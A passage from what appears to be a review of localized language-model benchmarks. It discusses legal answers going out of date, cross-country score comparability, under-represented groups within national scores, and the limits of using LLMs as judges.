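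Local tests go out of date, especially when they cover law. Daniel and colleagues describe LatamBoard's benchmarks as "built once, and measured forever", which may work for extracting names from a document but not for speed limits or benefits. If the law changes the answers to 10 of 200 questions and nobody updates them, a model that answers correctly under the current law loses 5 percentage points. The effective dates make it easier to find those questions, but someone still has to check them. A public body could do this, such as the Institute of the Estonian Language, which has a leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, with six benchmarks in Estonian and openly published data. Daniel and colleagues leave open who would maintain LatamBoard's benchmarks and pay for the computing.

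Scores from different countries are hard to compare because, as with INCLUDE-2.0, one country's questions may be harder than another's. A shared marking protocol standardises the scoring but not the difficulty. Such differences hardly matter to someone choosing a model for use in Peru, who can compare all the models on the same Peruvian test. Researchers who want to compare countries can start from the same practical problems in each, as *Place Matters* did with its legal questions, though the answers may still be harder to find in one country than in another.

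A national score can hide poor results for a minority, or even a majority. Kerche and colleagues used French as the local language for Haiti, although most Haitians mainly speak Haitian Creole. Samiksha's question writers were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university, so the questions may leave out what older or less educated people would ask.

Separate scores would reveal such gaps, but only with enough questions for each group. If 20 of a test's 200 questions concern a minority and the model gets 14 of those 20 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on them runs from 48% to 85%. The test's makers could write 200 questions for each group and weight the groups by population in the national score.

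LLM judges may share the biases of the models they mark. In Samiksha, the two LLM judges agreed with each other much more than with people, so agreement between two LLM judges is poor evidence that a mark is right. For legal facts, test makers can avoid much of the problem by comparing short replies with a checked answer. Longer advice still needs human raters, at least for a sample of the replies.

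Hamna and colleagues suggest having LLM judges sort large numbers of replies and having people check the most important or risky ones. This would save time, but the judges gave high marks to replies in which people found faults. If people check only the replies a judge flags, they will miss many of those faults, so they should also check a random sample of the replies it passes.
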